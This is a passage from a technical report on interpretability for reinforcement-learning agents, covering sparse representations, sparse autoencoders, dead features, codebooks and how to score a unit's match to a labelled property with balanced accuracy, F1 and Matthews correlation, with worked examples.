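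Sparse codes can also make learning easier. When two states activate the same neurons, changing the value estimate for one also changes the estimate for the other. *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents with sparse codes performed much better than agents with dense ones when learning step by step, and linked the gain to less of this interference. The sparsity came from a method designed to produce it, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training also produces sparse codes.

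Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, followed agents as they learned to move an object to the centre of an arena. More and more neurons fell silent during training. Neurons that tracked the value of a position halfway through training tended to stay active, while those that did not tended to fall silent. Silencing the neurons that tracked value made the trained agents perform worse.

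Suhaimi and colleagues also compared 1,620 network designs and training settings. Two features of the network increased sparseness most. One was a shared network for choosing actions and estimating value, which the maze agent also has. The other was dropout in a layer near the output, which randomly switches off neurons in that layer during training. Dropout is known to encourage sparse activity, so an agent trained with it is a weaker example of sparsity that arises by itself.

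Inactive units can also be a sign of damage to the network. Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant neurons grew steadily as agents learned to play Atari games. They attribute this mainly to moving training targets, which the agent calculates from its own changing value estimates. Dormant neurons also increased in an image classifier when they kept shuffling its labels during training, but decreased when the labels stayed fixed. Removing dormant neurons did not affect the agents' performance.

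This account could explain the neurons in the maze agent that were never active. It does not explain the sparsity of the others, which made up nearly all of the layer and responded to different images. A search for concept-like units depends on these selective neurons. The need to distinguish states more plausibly explains their sparsity, though there is still little evidence for this.

### Evidence from other agents

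Clay, Pipa and colleagues later published the self-supervised maze work in a journal as *Development of Few-Shot Learning Capabilities in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). The paper comes from the same group and uses the same kind of setup, so an independent test must use other agents.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) seems at first to provide a counterexample. Norton trained agents on four Atari games and counted the active neurons in a layer of 64. In ordinary agents, between 49 and 64 were active. The layer became sparse only when Norton froze the image-processing layers at their random starting weights. These agents had 1 to 3 active neurons for a version of Pong without randomness, 19 to 26 for Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders.

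However, Norton counts a neuron as active if its average activation over the whole recording exceeds 0.01. The comparable figure for the maze agent is the 91% of neurons that were active at least once, which is within the 77% to 100% that Norton found in ordinary agents. Norton's count doesn't measure how many neurons are active at the same time. If each of 64 neurons had an activation of 1 in 3% of states and 0 in the rest, every neuron would average 0.03 and count as active, but only about two would be active in a typical state. Norton's ordinary agents could therefore have as few neurons active at once as the maze agent, or they could have many more.

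The frozen agents use few neurons overall, but this kind of sparsity is of little help in finding concepts. If three neurons carry everything an agent needs for Pong, each probably has to be active in many different situations and help represent several things. To get neurons that pick out particular situations, a reader needs few neurons to be active in each state.

Norton's results for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, are another reason for caution. An agent can get about 65% of the best score by always moving up, without looking at the screen, and some of the frozen agents had a few active neurons that Norton could switch off without changing the score.

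## Learning sparse units from recorded activations

In many agents, most neurons are active much of the time or respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder can still extract rarely active units from a layer of such neurons, because it learns directions across the whole layer. It is trained on the saved activations after the agent's training ends and doesn't change the agent.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

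Let x be the list of activations in one recorded state, with one number per neuron. The SAE turns x into a list z with one activation per SAE feature, then turns z into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The encoder weights E determine what each feature responds to, and c shifts the threshold at which it becomes active. The decoder D has one column per feature, called the feature's direction, which gives how much the feature raises or lowers each neuron's rebuilt activation. The offset b is subtracted before encoding and added back after decoding. Together, the directions form the dictionary, which usually has several times as many features as the layer has neurons.

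Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over the recorded states:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Any code that loses no information, including a plain copy of the neurons, would minimise this term. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the total activation of the features multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets. Ahmed and colleagues explain why the two terms together favour meaningful features. If a quantity is present in few states and has one direction, a single feature can reconstruct it wherever it appears and add nothing to the penalty elsewhere.

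The network could halve the penalty without changing x̂ by halving every activation in z and doubling every column of D. Researchers prevent this by keeping each column of D at length 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the usual precautions, along with monitoring the share of active features and checking the reconstruction on held-out activations.

### One activation vector by hand

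Take a layer of three neurons and an SAE with four features, A to D. In one state the activations are x = (1.8, 1.8, 1.4). Subtracting the offset b = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) gives the encoder's input, x − b = (1.3, 1.6, 1.0). For simplicity, each feature's encoder weights are the same as its direction, although a real SAE learns the two separately.

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | Keeping the top two | With c = −0.1 |
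|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| D | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum for A is 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. A sparse code should drop faint responses like B's, for example by keeping only the two largest sums. The decoder then adds 2.06 times direction A and 1.00 times direction C to the offset, which gives (1.74, 1.85, 1.40). The squared error is about 0.006.

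An SAE with an L1 penalty can remove the trace by lowering every sum by 0.1, as in the last column. The reconstruction becomes (1.68, 1.77, 1.30), with a larger squared error of 0.026, but with λ = 0.2 the total loss is 0.598, lower than the 0.618 for the more accurate code. The penalty lowers the activations of A and C even though the same two features are active, an effect Shi and colleagues also point out.

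The example also shows how a feature can be both distributed and sparse. Feature A is distributed because its direction covers neurons 1 and 2, and neuron 2 also takes part in B and D. A is also sparse if it is active in only 5% of the states in the full recording, even if neurons 1 and 2 are active in all of them. Feature C coincides with a single neuron, which the method allows. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), every readable SAE feature was already present in one of the agent's own channels.

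### L1 penalty or top k

A top-k SAE keeps only the k largest activations, so it needs no L1 penalty and the researcher can set the number of active features directly. With L1, the researcher has to adjust λ by trial and error to get the desired number. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports switching to top-k after preliminary L1 runs made poor use of the dictionary.

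Top k gives every state the same number of active features, so an empty corridor gets as many as a room with a door, a key and a sphere. Some of the corridor's features may then fit only noise. The BatchTopK variant limits the total across a batch of states, so busy states can have more active features. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

Other penalties can also produce selective units. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, trained autoencoders on camera images from a simulated arena, penalizing units for being active together. They found this more reliable than an L1 penalty. Most of the units responded in only one or two places, while units trained without the penalty responded almost everywhere. A linear readout could recover position equally well from both codes, so the penalty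 had changed which information single units tracked but not the information in the whole code. These autoencoders worked on images, so the result does not show what an agent's own layer contains.

### Dead features

A dead feature never becomes active and wastes part of the dictionary. Training has trouble repairing dead features because they have no effect on the reconstruction, so they receive no signal about how to change.

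Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different networks. Almost no features died on GPT-2, a language model, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model. They traced the difference to neurons whose activation is large on average but hardly varies. Suppose one neuron is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a starting weight of 0.01 on that neuron gets a constant input of about +10 from it and is active in every state, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and is never active.

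The share of dead features depends on γ, the length of the vector of neuron averages divided by the length of the vector of their standard deviations. With random starting weights and a recording of 100,000 states, the share of features whose sums are negative in every state is roughly Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 2% at γ = 2 and 39% at γ = 15. Under top k, additional features die because their sums are sometimes positive but never among the k largest. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted both kinds of death well. Subtracting each neuron's average before training reduced the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

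None of these networks was a game-playing agent, but anyone with recorded activations can calculate γ. If a neuron's activation is 10 in 5% of states and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 2.2, so a layer of such neurons has a γ of only 0.23. The average is therefore an unlikely cause in a layer that is already sparse.

Simon and colleagues found a second cause of dead features that could matter more for agents. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, features that point in other directions rarely rank among the top k. Rescaling the data so that all directions vary equally removed this cause of dead features. The first maze agent may have this problem, since a few components captured most of its variance.

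Another common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. The weather study used this loss and found that SAEs with a small k took much longer to recover. It counted a feature as dead after 5 million activation vectors without appearing in the top k. The count is less certain with smaller recordings. Even if states were independent, a feature active in one of every 5,000 states on average would have a 14% chance of never appearing among 10,000.

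### Ms. Pac-Man

DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied SAEs to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. A deep Q-network estimates the return of every possible action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. DuPlessie trained 24 of them for 20,000 games each, and their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. Each then played 20,000 more games with its weights frozen. In these games, the previous action replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time, to stop the agents from replaying a memorised sequence.

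The SAEs learned from the activations of the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. They had 2,048 features and a k of 50. About 70–85% of the features were never active over 2,500 games.

DuPlessie inspected several of the live features by hand. Feature 748 is active in 7.97% of frames, most strongly when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after picking up a power-up. Removing it makes the agent rate moves down and to the right more highly, which is consistent with the feature discouraging a return to a corner where the agent has already collected most of the points. Feature 63, active in 0.56% of frames, is harder to name because it steers the agent up and right towards a power-up in some frames and right towards an edible ghost in others.

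A feature with two meanings usually suggests that the dictionary is too small. DuPlessie rejects this explanation because many features were dead and so available for the second meaning. But a dead feature receives no training signal, so it may be unable to take over the second meaning even if doing so would improve the reconstruction. The two meanings could therefore share a feature because too few features were live.

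Dead features also make the live ones active more often. If 50 features are active in each frame and only 307 to 614 are alive, the live features must be active in 8–16% of frames on average. By DuPlessie's rule of thumb, features active in more than about 10% or less than about 0.1% of inputs are unlikely to be readable. Many of the live features fell between these limits, and most of those looked readable, though a large minority did not. One person judged readability by inspection, without scoring the features against labelled properties.

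The best agents tended to have a moderate number of live features, and an inverted-U (quadratic) curve explained 33% of the variation in score (p = 0.015). DuPlessie suggests that the SAEs may be finding the number of features that the game requires. The result is tentative because it comes from only 24 agents. Weaker agents may also lose their lives early and see fewer situations, which would leave more features inactive regardless of what the layer contains. Giving every agent the same frames would test this explanation.

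### The Game of Hidden Rules

Tan and colleagues used labelled concepts to evaluate their SAE. Their shape-sorting agent is a transformer whose layers have 256 neurons, and they trained the SAE on its activations at the moments when it chose a move. To the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty they added a third term:

0.1 × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the list of scores the agent gives its possible actions, and G is a linear readout that predicts these scores from the SAE features. The term rewards features that keep information about behaviour, which training for reconstruction alone might lose if that information accounts for little of the layer's variation.

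They measured precision and recall for each concept, such as "the chosen object is a star". A feature's precision is the share of its active states in which the concept holds. For each required precision τ, they collected all features that reached it and calculated the group's recall, the share of states where the concept holds in which at least one of these features was active. They plotted recall as τ rose from 0.30 to 0.98, using 10,000 held-out samples.

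| Concepts | Average recall over all τ | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Precision of the whole group at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The buckets have perfect recall, but when any feature in a bucket's group is active, the agent chooses that bucket only about half the time. This can happen even if every feature is precise. Suppose ten features are each active in 100 states, of which 90 have the concept. If those 90 states are the same for every feature but the other ten are different for each, the group is active in 190 states and its precision is only 47%. A high curve therefore means that precise features together cover the concept, but not that the group or any single feature separates the concept from everything else.

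The third term of the loss also trains the features to predict the agent's action, which includes its choice of bucket, so the bucket result is less surprising. The shapes are a somewhat better test, although they also depend on which object the agent chooses. Training an SAE without the action term would show how much of the match depends on that term.

Some single features had a clear meaning. One of them, feature 8720, was active when the agent correctly put squares into bucket 2. Its index implies a dictionary at least 34 times the size of the layer. With so many candidates for eight concepts, some features will look precise by chance.

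### Choosing the settings

Each setting has typical signs of a bad choice, most of which are visible before any labels come into use.

| Choice | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Too few features | High error on held-out episodes; one feature responds to unrelated situations |
| Too many features | Many are dead, or active in only one or two episodes |
| k too large or λ too small | Features are active in a large share of states, or merely copy single neurons |
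| k too small or λ too large | High error; broad features break up into narrow ones |
| Too little varied play | Features respond to one episode, place or step number |
| Unlucky random seed | A feature has no counterpart in a second SAE |

Researchers often report reconstruction error as explained variance, the share of the layer's variation that the reconstruction captures. The Sokoban study kept only SAEs that exceeded 90%. A high figure is necessary but is weak evidence of the features' quality. If only about eight neurons in a layer are active in each state, an SAE with a k of 50 can reach nearly 100% by copying them.

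Frequency limits can also discard good units. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses the same limits as DuPlessie. Features active in under 0.1% of cases count as dead, and those active in over 10% count as overactive. In the constructed maze, "early" holds in 20% of states and "no key" in 60%, so a 10% cutoff would discard a unit that matched either property perfectly.

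### Larger dictionaries and feature splitting

Increasing the size of a dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature remains but fails to activate in the cases that a narrower feature covers. Both can make a property look poorly represented, because no single unit tracks all of it. If splitting continued without limit, the choice of dictionary size would largely determine which concepts a study finds.

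Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it does not continue. Their theory assumes that a network forms each activation by adding up a few "atomic" features from a large fixed set. A small dictionary might save space with a mixed feature such as "door and key". But once doors and keys also occur separately, the mixed feature needs corrections, and separate "door" and "key" features can represent the activations with fewer features active at once.

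They derive from this assumption which atomic features a dictionary of size m will recover. Let T(m) be the summed frequency of all features except the m most frequently active. A good enough SAE recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times T(m). As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE keeps the common features and adds rarer ones. The proof assumes the SAE may use as many active features per input as the true description needs.

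The test used two models that turn text into lists of numbers, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in each of the five larger sizes. Two directions counted as a close match if the cosine of the angle between them (their cosine similarity) was at least 0.7.

Splitting did occur at intermediate sizes. A feature for words starting with "a" covered 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% with 2,048 features and 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest ones. Similarly, in a maze with ordinary doors and level doors, an SAE with room for one feature might learn "door". With room for two, it might learn the two kinds of door and lose the general feature, and with room for three it could represent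 all three.

Splitting is therefore a reason to try a larger k as well as a different dictionary size. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of standard SAEs, distinguishing features that sparse coding could recover in principle from those that SAEs recover in practice. It also cites earlier work in which nested dictionaries, whose smaller parts must work by themselves, reduced absorption. Nobody has yet repeated the test of Peng and colleagues on a reinforcement-learning agent. Training SAEs of three or four sizes on an agent's layer would take little compute, and a unit that appears in all of them is a safer basis for a claim than one found at a single size.

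### Too little varied play

No SAE setting can make up for situations missing from the recording. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, separating them does not improve reconstruction. If an agent only ever opens red doors, for example, the SAE could learn a single feature for both "red" and "about to open a door".

In the constructed maze, "early" and "no key" overlap. An SAE could learn a feature for each, or it could split the states without a key into early and later ones and have no feature for "no key". Both versions can rebuild the activations equally well.

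Features are more likely to memorise episodes when the recordings contain few distinct ones. In the chess study, some features overfitted to particular sequences of moves and worked like look-up tables. Recording games from more starting positions helps more than recording more steps of the same games.

### Features that change with the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features because they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30%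 for SAEs with 131,072 features on a larger model.

Top-k SAEs were less stable than those with an L1 penalty, and larger dictionaries were less stable than smaller ones. These findings are compatible with the atomic theory, because the common features of a small dictionary can persist while the many rare features that a large one adds vary from run to run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature of a given SAE. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones (0.18% of the time against 0.44%). Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers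 removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity.

The unstable features together covered much the same region of the layer in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each SAE had divided this region along different axes. The same could happen with an agent's position in a maze. One SAE might divide the floor into rooms and another into strips, so whether a feature matched the label "in the left half" would depend on the seed.

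It is therefore sensible to train at least five SAEs with different seeds and report how many contain each matched feature. Picking the seed with the best match would be another way of fitting the units to the labels. Features with readable names still need this check, because Paulo and Belrose found readable features that appeared in only one run, and SAEs trained on untrained networks can also yield features with plausible names.

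### Matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation is an older way to find directions without labels. It approximates a table of activations, with one row per state and one column per neuron, as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One holds each component's activation in each state, and the other holds each component's direction. Because components can only add to each other, they often correspond to recognisable parts.

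This method found directions for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in an agent that played the platform game CoinRun, some years before researchers tried SAEs on game-playing agents. Most of these directions were close to a single channel of the network. The method normally uses fewer components than there are neurons, so it gives a useful summary of a layer but cannot separate a larger number of overlapping features. It also doesn't push components to be rarely active.

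### Codebooks

A codebook makes the units discrete. In its basic form, vector quantisation, a network learns a list of vectors, called codes, and replaces each activation vector with the nearest code. If the codes are (2, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2), the vector (1.8, 1.8, 1.4) from the worked example becomes (2, 2, 1), because its squared distance to that code is 0.24, compared with 4.24 to the other. A code is either in use or not, so matching it to a yes-or-no property requires no cut-off.

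*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such codes have consistent meanings. The researchers used IRIS, an agent that turns each image into codes from a codebook of 512 and learns to predict how the codes will change. It played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. For each code, the researchers used heatmaps to find the image regions that most influenced it, and cut these regions out. They then used an image classifier to measure how similar each code's cut-outs were to each other.

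For most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more alike than randomly chosen ones. Only a few codes consistently picked out something recognisable, such as stone, grass, water or the numbers in the inventory. Pairs of codes did a little better, but each of the two most promising pairs occurred in only about 0.1% of observations, and all occurrences of one pair came from a single episode. Eaton and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which makes the codes rebuild the whole image together, so nothing forces any one of them to represent a single object.

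The test is also limited because about 90% of the heatmaps were empty, and the classifier was trained on photographs, not small crops of a pixelated game. Cut-outs would also fail to show a code for something without a fixed appearance, such as "early in the episode". Scoring each code directly against labelled game variables would avoid these problems.

Codebooks did much better inside transformers. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaced each layer's activations with the sum of the k codes most similar to them, then continued training the network on its original task. In one experiment, a network with 128 neurons per layer had to predict sequences from a system with 100 hidden states. Codes identified these states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. Swapping in the codes for another state shifted the network's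 predictions to match that state.

The different objectives may explain the contrast, since Tamkin and colleagues trained their codes for the prediction task itself, while IRIS trained its codes to reconstruct an image. But the network with the clear codes made valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original. Allowing 128 codes per layer instead of one raised this to 96%. Performance was much worse when they fitted the codebooks without changing the rest of the network. If the rest of the network is retrained with the codebook, however, the codes reveal the units of the retrained network, which may differ from those of the agent that a study set out to explain.

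## Scoring a match with balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy measures how well a unit's activity separates states that have a property from states that don't, giving the two groups equal weight whatever their sizes. This suits rare properties, for which ordinary accuracy gives a high score to a unit that is never active. But a unit can also score well because it tracks an overlapping property, or by chance in a search over many units. Even a unit with a good score may be active mostly in states without the property.

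### The four counts

Once a researcher has chosen a cut-off for "active", every state falls into one of four groups.

| | Property holds | Property does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Unit inactive | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of positive states in which the unit is active, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of negative states in which it is inactive, TN / (TN + FP). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

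In the constructed maze, the agent opens a door in 500 of the 10,000 states. Suppose a unit is active in 400 of these rewarding states and in 950 of the other 9,500. Its sensitivity is 400/500 = 0.80, its specificity is 8,550/9,500 = 0.90, and its balanced accuracy is 0.85.

The example is constructed because no published study seems to have used balanced accuracy to score an agent's units on timing, baseline or reward labels. The closest studies use other measures. For example, Jin and colleagues rank SAE features by how well the features' activity lines up with events in a robot arm's motion.

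The table compares the constructed unit with one that is never active.

| Measure | Calculation | Constructed unit | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all states | 0.895 | 0.95 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.30 | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.43 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | correlation between the two yes-or-no columns | 0.45 | undefined |

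A balanced accuracy of 0.85 means that if someone tosses a fair coin to choose between the rewarding states and the others, then picks a state at random from that group, the unit's activity will classify it correctly 85% of the time. A unit that never activates is right only when the coin selects the other states, so it scores 0.5.

A precision of 0.30 means the agent is opening a door in only 30% of the states where the unit is active. A person watching a video of those states would mostly see other situations, and might reject the name "rewarding". Precision can be this low while balanced accuracy is high because there are 19 negative states for every positive one. A false-alarm rate of 10% produces 950 false alarms, while a hit rate of 80% produces only 400 hits. F1 combines precision with sensitivity, so it is low here too.

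Accuracy ranks the silent unit above the constructed one. If p is the property's prevalence, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

At a prevalence of 5%, specificity has 95% of the weight in ordinary accuracy. When the classes are equal in size, p is 0.5 and the formula becomes the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is balanced accuracy. Ordinary accuracy was therefore enough for Clay and colleagues, whose test sets had classes of equal size.

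An early search for selective neurons used ordinary accuracy, which is misleading when a feature is rare. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag. For each feature of the game, they fitted a decision tree with a single split, which picks the neuron and cut-off that best separate steps where the feature holds from steps where it doesn't. They called the neuron distinctly selective if the tree's accuracy exceeded 97% over 450,000 steps. But if a feature holds in only 2% of steps, always predicting "no" is 98% accurate. The criterion is therefore hard to meet for common features, but meeting it for a rare one is weak evidence that the neuron is selective.

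A score should also come with a range, and *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (2010) proposes reporting a probability distribution for balanced accuracy instead of a single value. If the states are independent and all values of sensitivity and specificity were equally likely beforehand, the constructed unit's balanced accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.83 and 0.87. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 positive states, so recording more states without a reward would hardly narrow the range. If the states are so similar that they provide only as much information as a tenth as many independent states, the range widens to about 0.79 to 0.90.

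### Choosing the cut-off for "active"

Many papers instead report Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The constructed unit has a J of 0.70. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures always rank units in the same order (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*). A J of zero corresponds to guessing. A negative J means the unit is more often active when the property is absent, so it can serve as a detector of that absence. Researchers need to decide before the final scoring whether to treat a unit as a detector of the property or of its absence.

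Suppose the researcher tries four cut-offs on the constructed unit, using the episodes set aside for matching units to properties. Rewarding states again make up 5% of the recording.

| Active if activation exceeds | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | J | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.835 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
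| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

J is highest at a cut-off of 1. F1 is highest at 2, where the unit misses half the rewarding states but gives far fewer false alarms. The researcher therefore has to choose the measure before choosing the cut-off. The researcher then keeps the cut-off fixed for the final scoring episodes, because choosing it on those episodes would fit it to chance patterns in them. Collot and colleagues likewise recommend tuning the cut-off on labelled data separate from the test data.

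Several cut-offs may tie for the best J, especially in a small recording. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) takes the midpoint of the tied range. If every cut-off from 1.0 to 1.4 tied, the midpoint would be 1.2, which leaves some room on either side if activations differ slightly in new episodes.

Trying fewer cut-offs reduces the risk of overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues allowed only four: zero, and 10%, 20% or 30% of a feature's largest activation. They included the higher cut-offs because weak activations tend to occur on many kinds of frames, while strong ones tend to occur on frames that look alike. Zero is a natural default for an SAE feature, and a higher cut-off should replace it only if it scores better on the matching episodes.

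The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. The curve for a unit unrelated to the property lies on the diagonal, and J is a point's height above the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive state has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Joining the four points in the table to the corners of the plot gives an AUC of about 0.90.

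If a unit is either on or off, its ROC curve has a single point between the corners, and the AUC equals the unit's balanced accuracy. For a graded unit, the AUC also reflects differences in strength that a yes-or-no reading discards. The AUC is useful for ranking candidates before choosing a cut-off, but a claim that a unit is active in some states and inactive in others requires a score at a stated cut-off.

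### When F1, precision or Matthews correlation serves better

Whether balanced accuracy is the right measure depends on what the score is for. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing an automatic judge, a classifier that estimates how often AI models misbehave. If the true share of misbehaviour is x, the judge will report

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

The difference between two models in the judge's reports is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. The same holds for a unit used to measure an agent's behaviour. The constructed unit is active in 13.5% of states when 5% are rewarding. It would be active in 17% of states in a recording where 10% are rewarding, so a true difference of 5 percentage points would appear as 3.5.

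With balanced accuracy, we can also compare matches across properties that differ in prevalence. The constructed unit's F1 would rise from 0.43 to 0.84 if rewarding states made up half the recording, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses macro F1, which averages the F1 of each class and also depends on prevalence.

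Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, address a different question, whether a proposed description fits what a unit responds to. They argue that a good measure should score the correct description higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. They tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of the positive labels from a correct set, or adding extra ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1, and intersection over union (the number of states where unit and property are both present, divided by the number where at least one is). For yes-or-no data, Pearson correlation is the same as Matthews correlation.

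Balanced accuracy failed because it barely dropped when half the labels of a rare concept were missing. To see why, suppose that in the constructed maze a unit is active in exactly the 500 states where the agent opens a door.

| Label | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 door openings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the door openings | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
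| All door openings and 500 other states | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

If half of the doors are red, the unit will score 0.99 for "opens a red door", even though it does not distinguish red doors from others. The score stays high because the unit's 250 false alarms are a small share of the 9,750 negative states. A label that is too broad, however, lowers balanced accuracy because the unit then misses half of the positive states.

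This weakness matters for concept-like units because they are supposed to be inactive in states without the property. For a rare property, it is therefore safer to report Matthews correlation as well. F1 serves much the same purpose, but it ignores true negatives, and its value changes if the researcher tests "key in hand" instead of "no key". Oikarinen and colleagues' paper swaps two of the terms used here. It treats the unit's activation as the label to predict, so its "recall" is what this report calls precision, and its "precision" is what this report calls sensitivity.

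Precision is the better choice when someone plans to act on a unit's activity, for example by stopping a robot. Ahmed and colleagues name a feature only if its precision is at least 0.9 and its sensitivity at least 0.05. A feature active in 45 rewarding states and 5 others would meet both conditions, although its balanced accuracy is only 0.54 because it misses most rewarding states. The constructed unit has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 but would fail, because it is active in too many other states as well as in most rewarding ones. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

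### A unit that tracks an overlapping property

Balanced accuracy can measure the overlap between "early" and "no key" in the constructed maze. A perfect unit for "no key" (baseline level) is active in all the early states and half of the later ones, so it scores 0.75 for "early".

The solution is to compare states that differ in one property but match on the other. Among the states without a key, this unit is always active, so its specificity is 0 and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

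Before looking at any activations, researchers can see how serious the overlaps are by treating each property as if it were a perfect unit and scoring it against the others.

| Perfect unit for | Score on "early" | Score on "no key" | Score on "rewarding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| No key | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rewarding | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.18 is as much a warning as the 0.75. A unit that is active whenever the agent holds a key would score 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 for "rewarding", because opening a door requires a key. The constructed unit's 0.85 is close to this, so that unit needs the same check. If all 950 of its false alarms occur while the agent holds a key, its specificity among the 4,000 states with a key is 2,550/3,500 = 0.73, and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.76. In that case, the unit still tracks something about opening doors, but part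 of its original score came from its correlation with holding a key.

If every combination of the two properties occurs in the recording, we can average the accuracy over the combinations to get a single score. *Physics of Agents* (2026) does this for predictions of how AI agents change their opinions. It divides the cases into four groups by whether the agent changes its mind and which opinion it ends up with. A rule that always predicts no change, or always predicts the more common opinion, is right in two groups and wrong in the other two, so it scores 0.5.

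For "early" and "no key", the four groups would be early and later states, each with and without a key. A unit that tracks only whether the key is missing would be right about early states without a key and later states with one, and wrong about the other two groups. One of the four groups is empty in this recording, so computing the score requires new episodes.

### A property split across several units

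Feature splitting, by contrast, lowers the scores of single units. Suppose three SAE features respond to door openings in different parts of the maze. They cover 40%, 30% and 30% of the rewarding states, with no overlap and no false alarms. Their balanced accuracies are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65. A researcher who looks only for the best single match would conclude that the agent represents "rewarding" poorly. But if the three features count as one unit that is active whenever any of them is, the score is 1.0.

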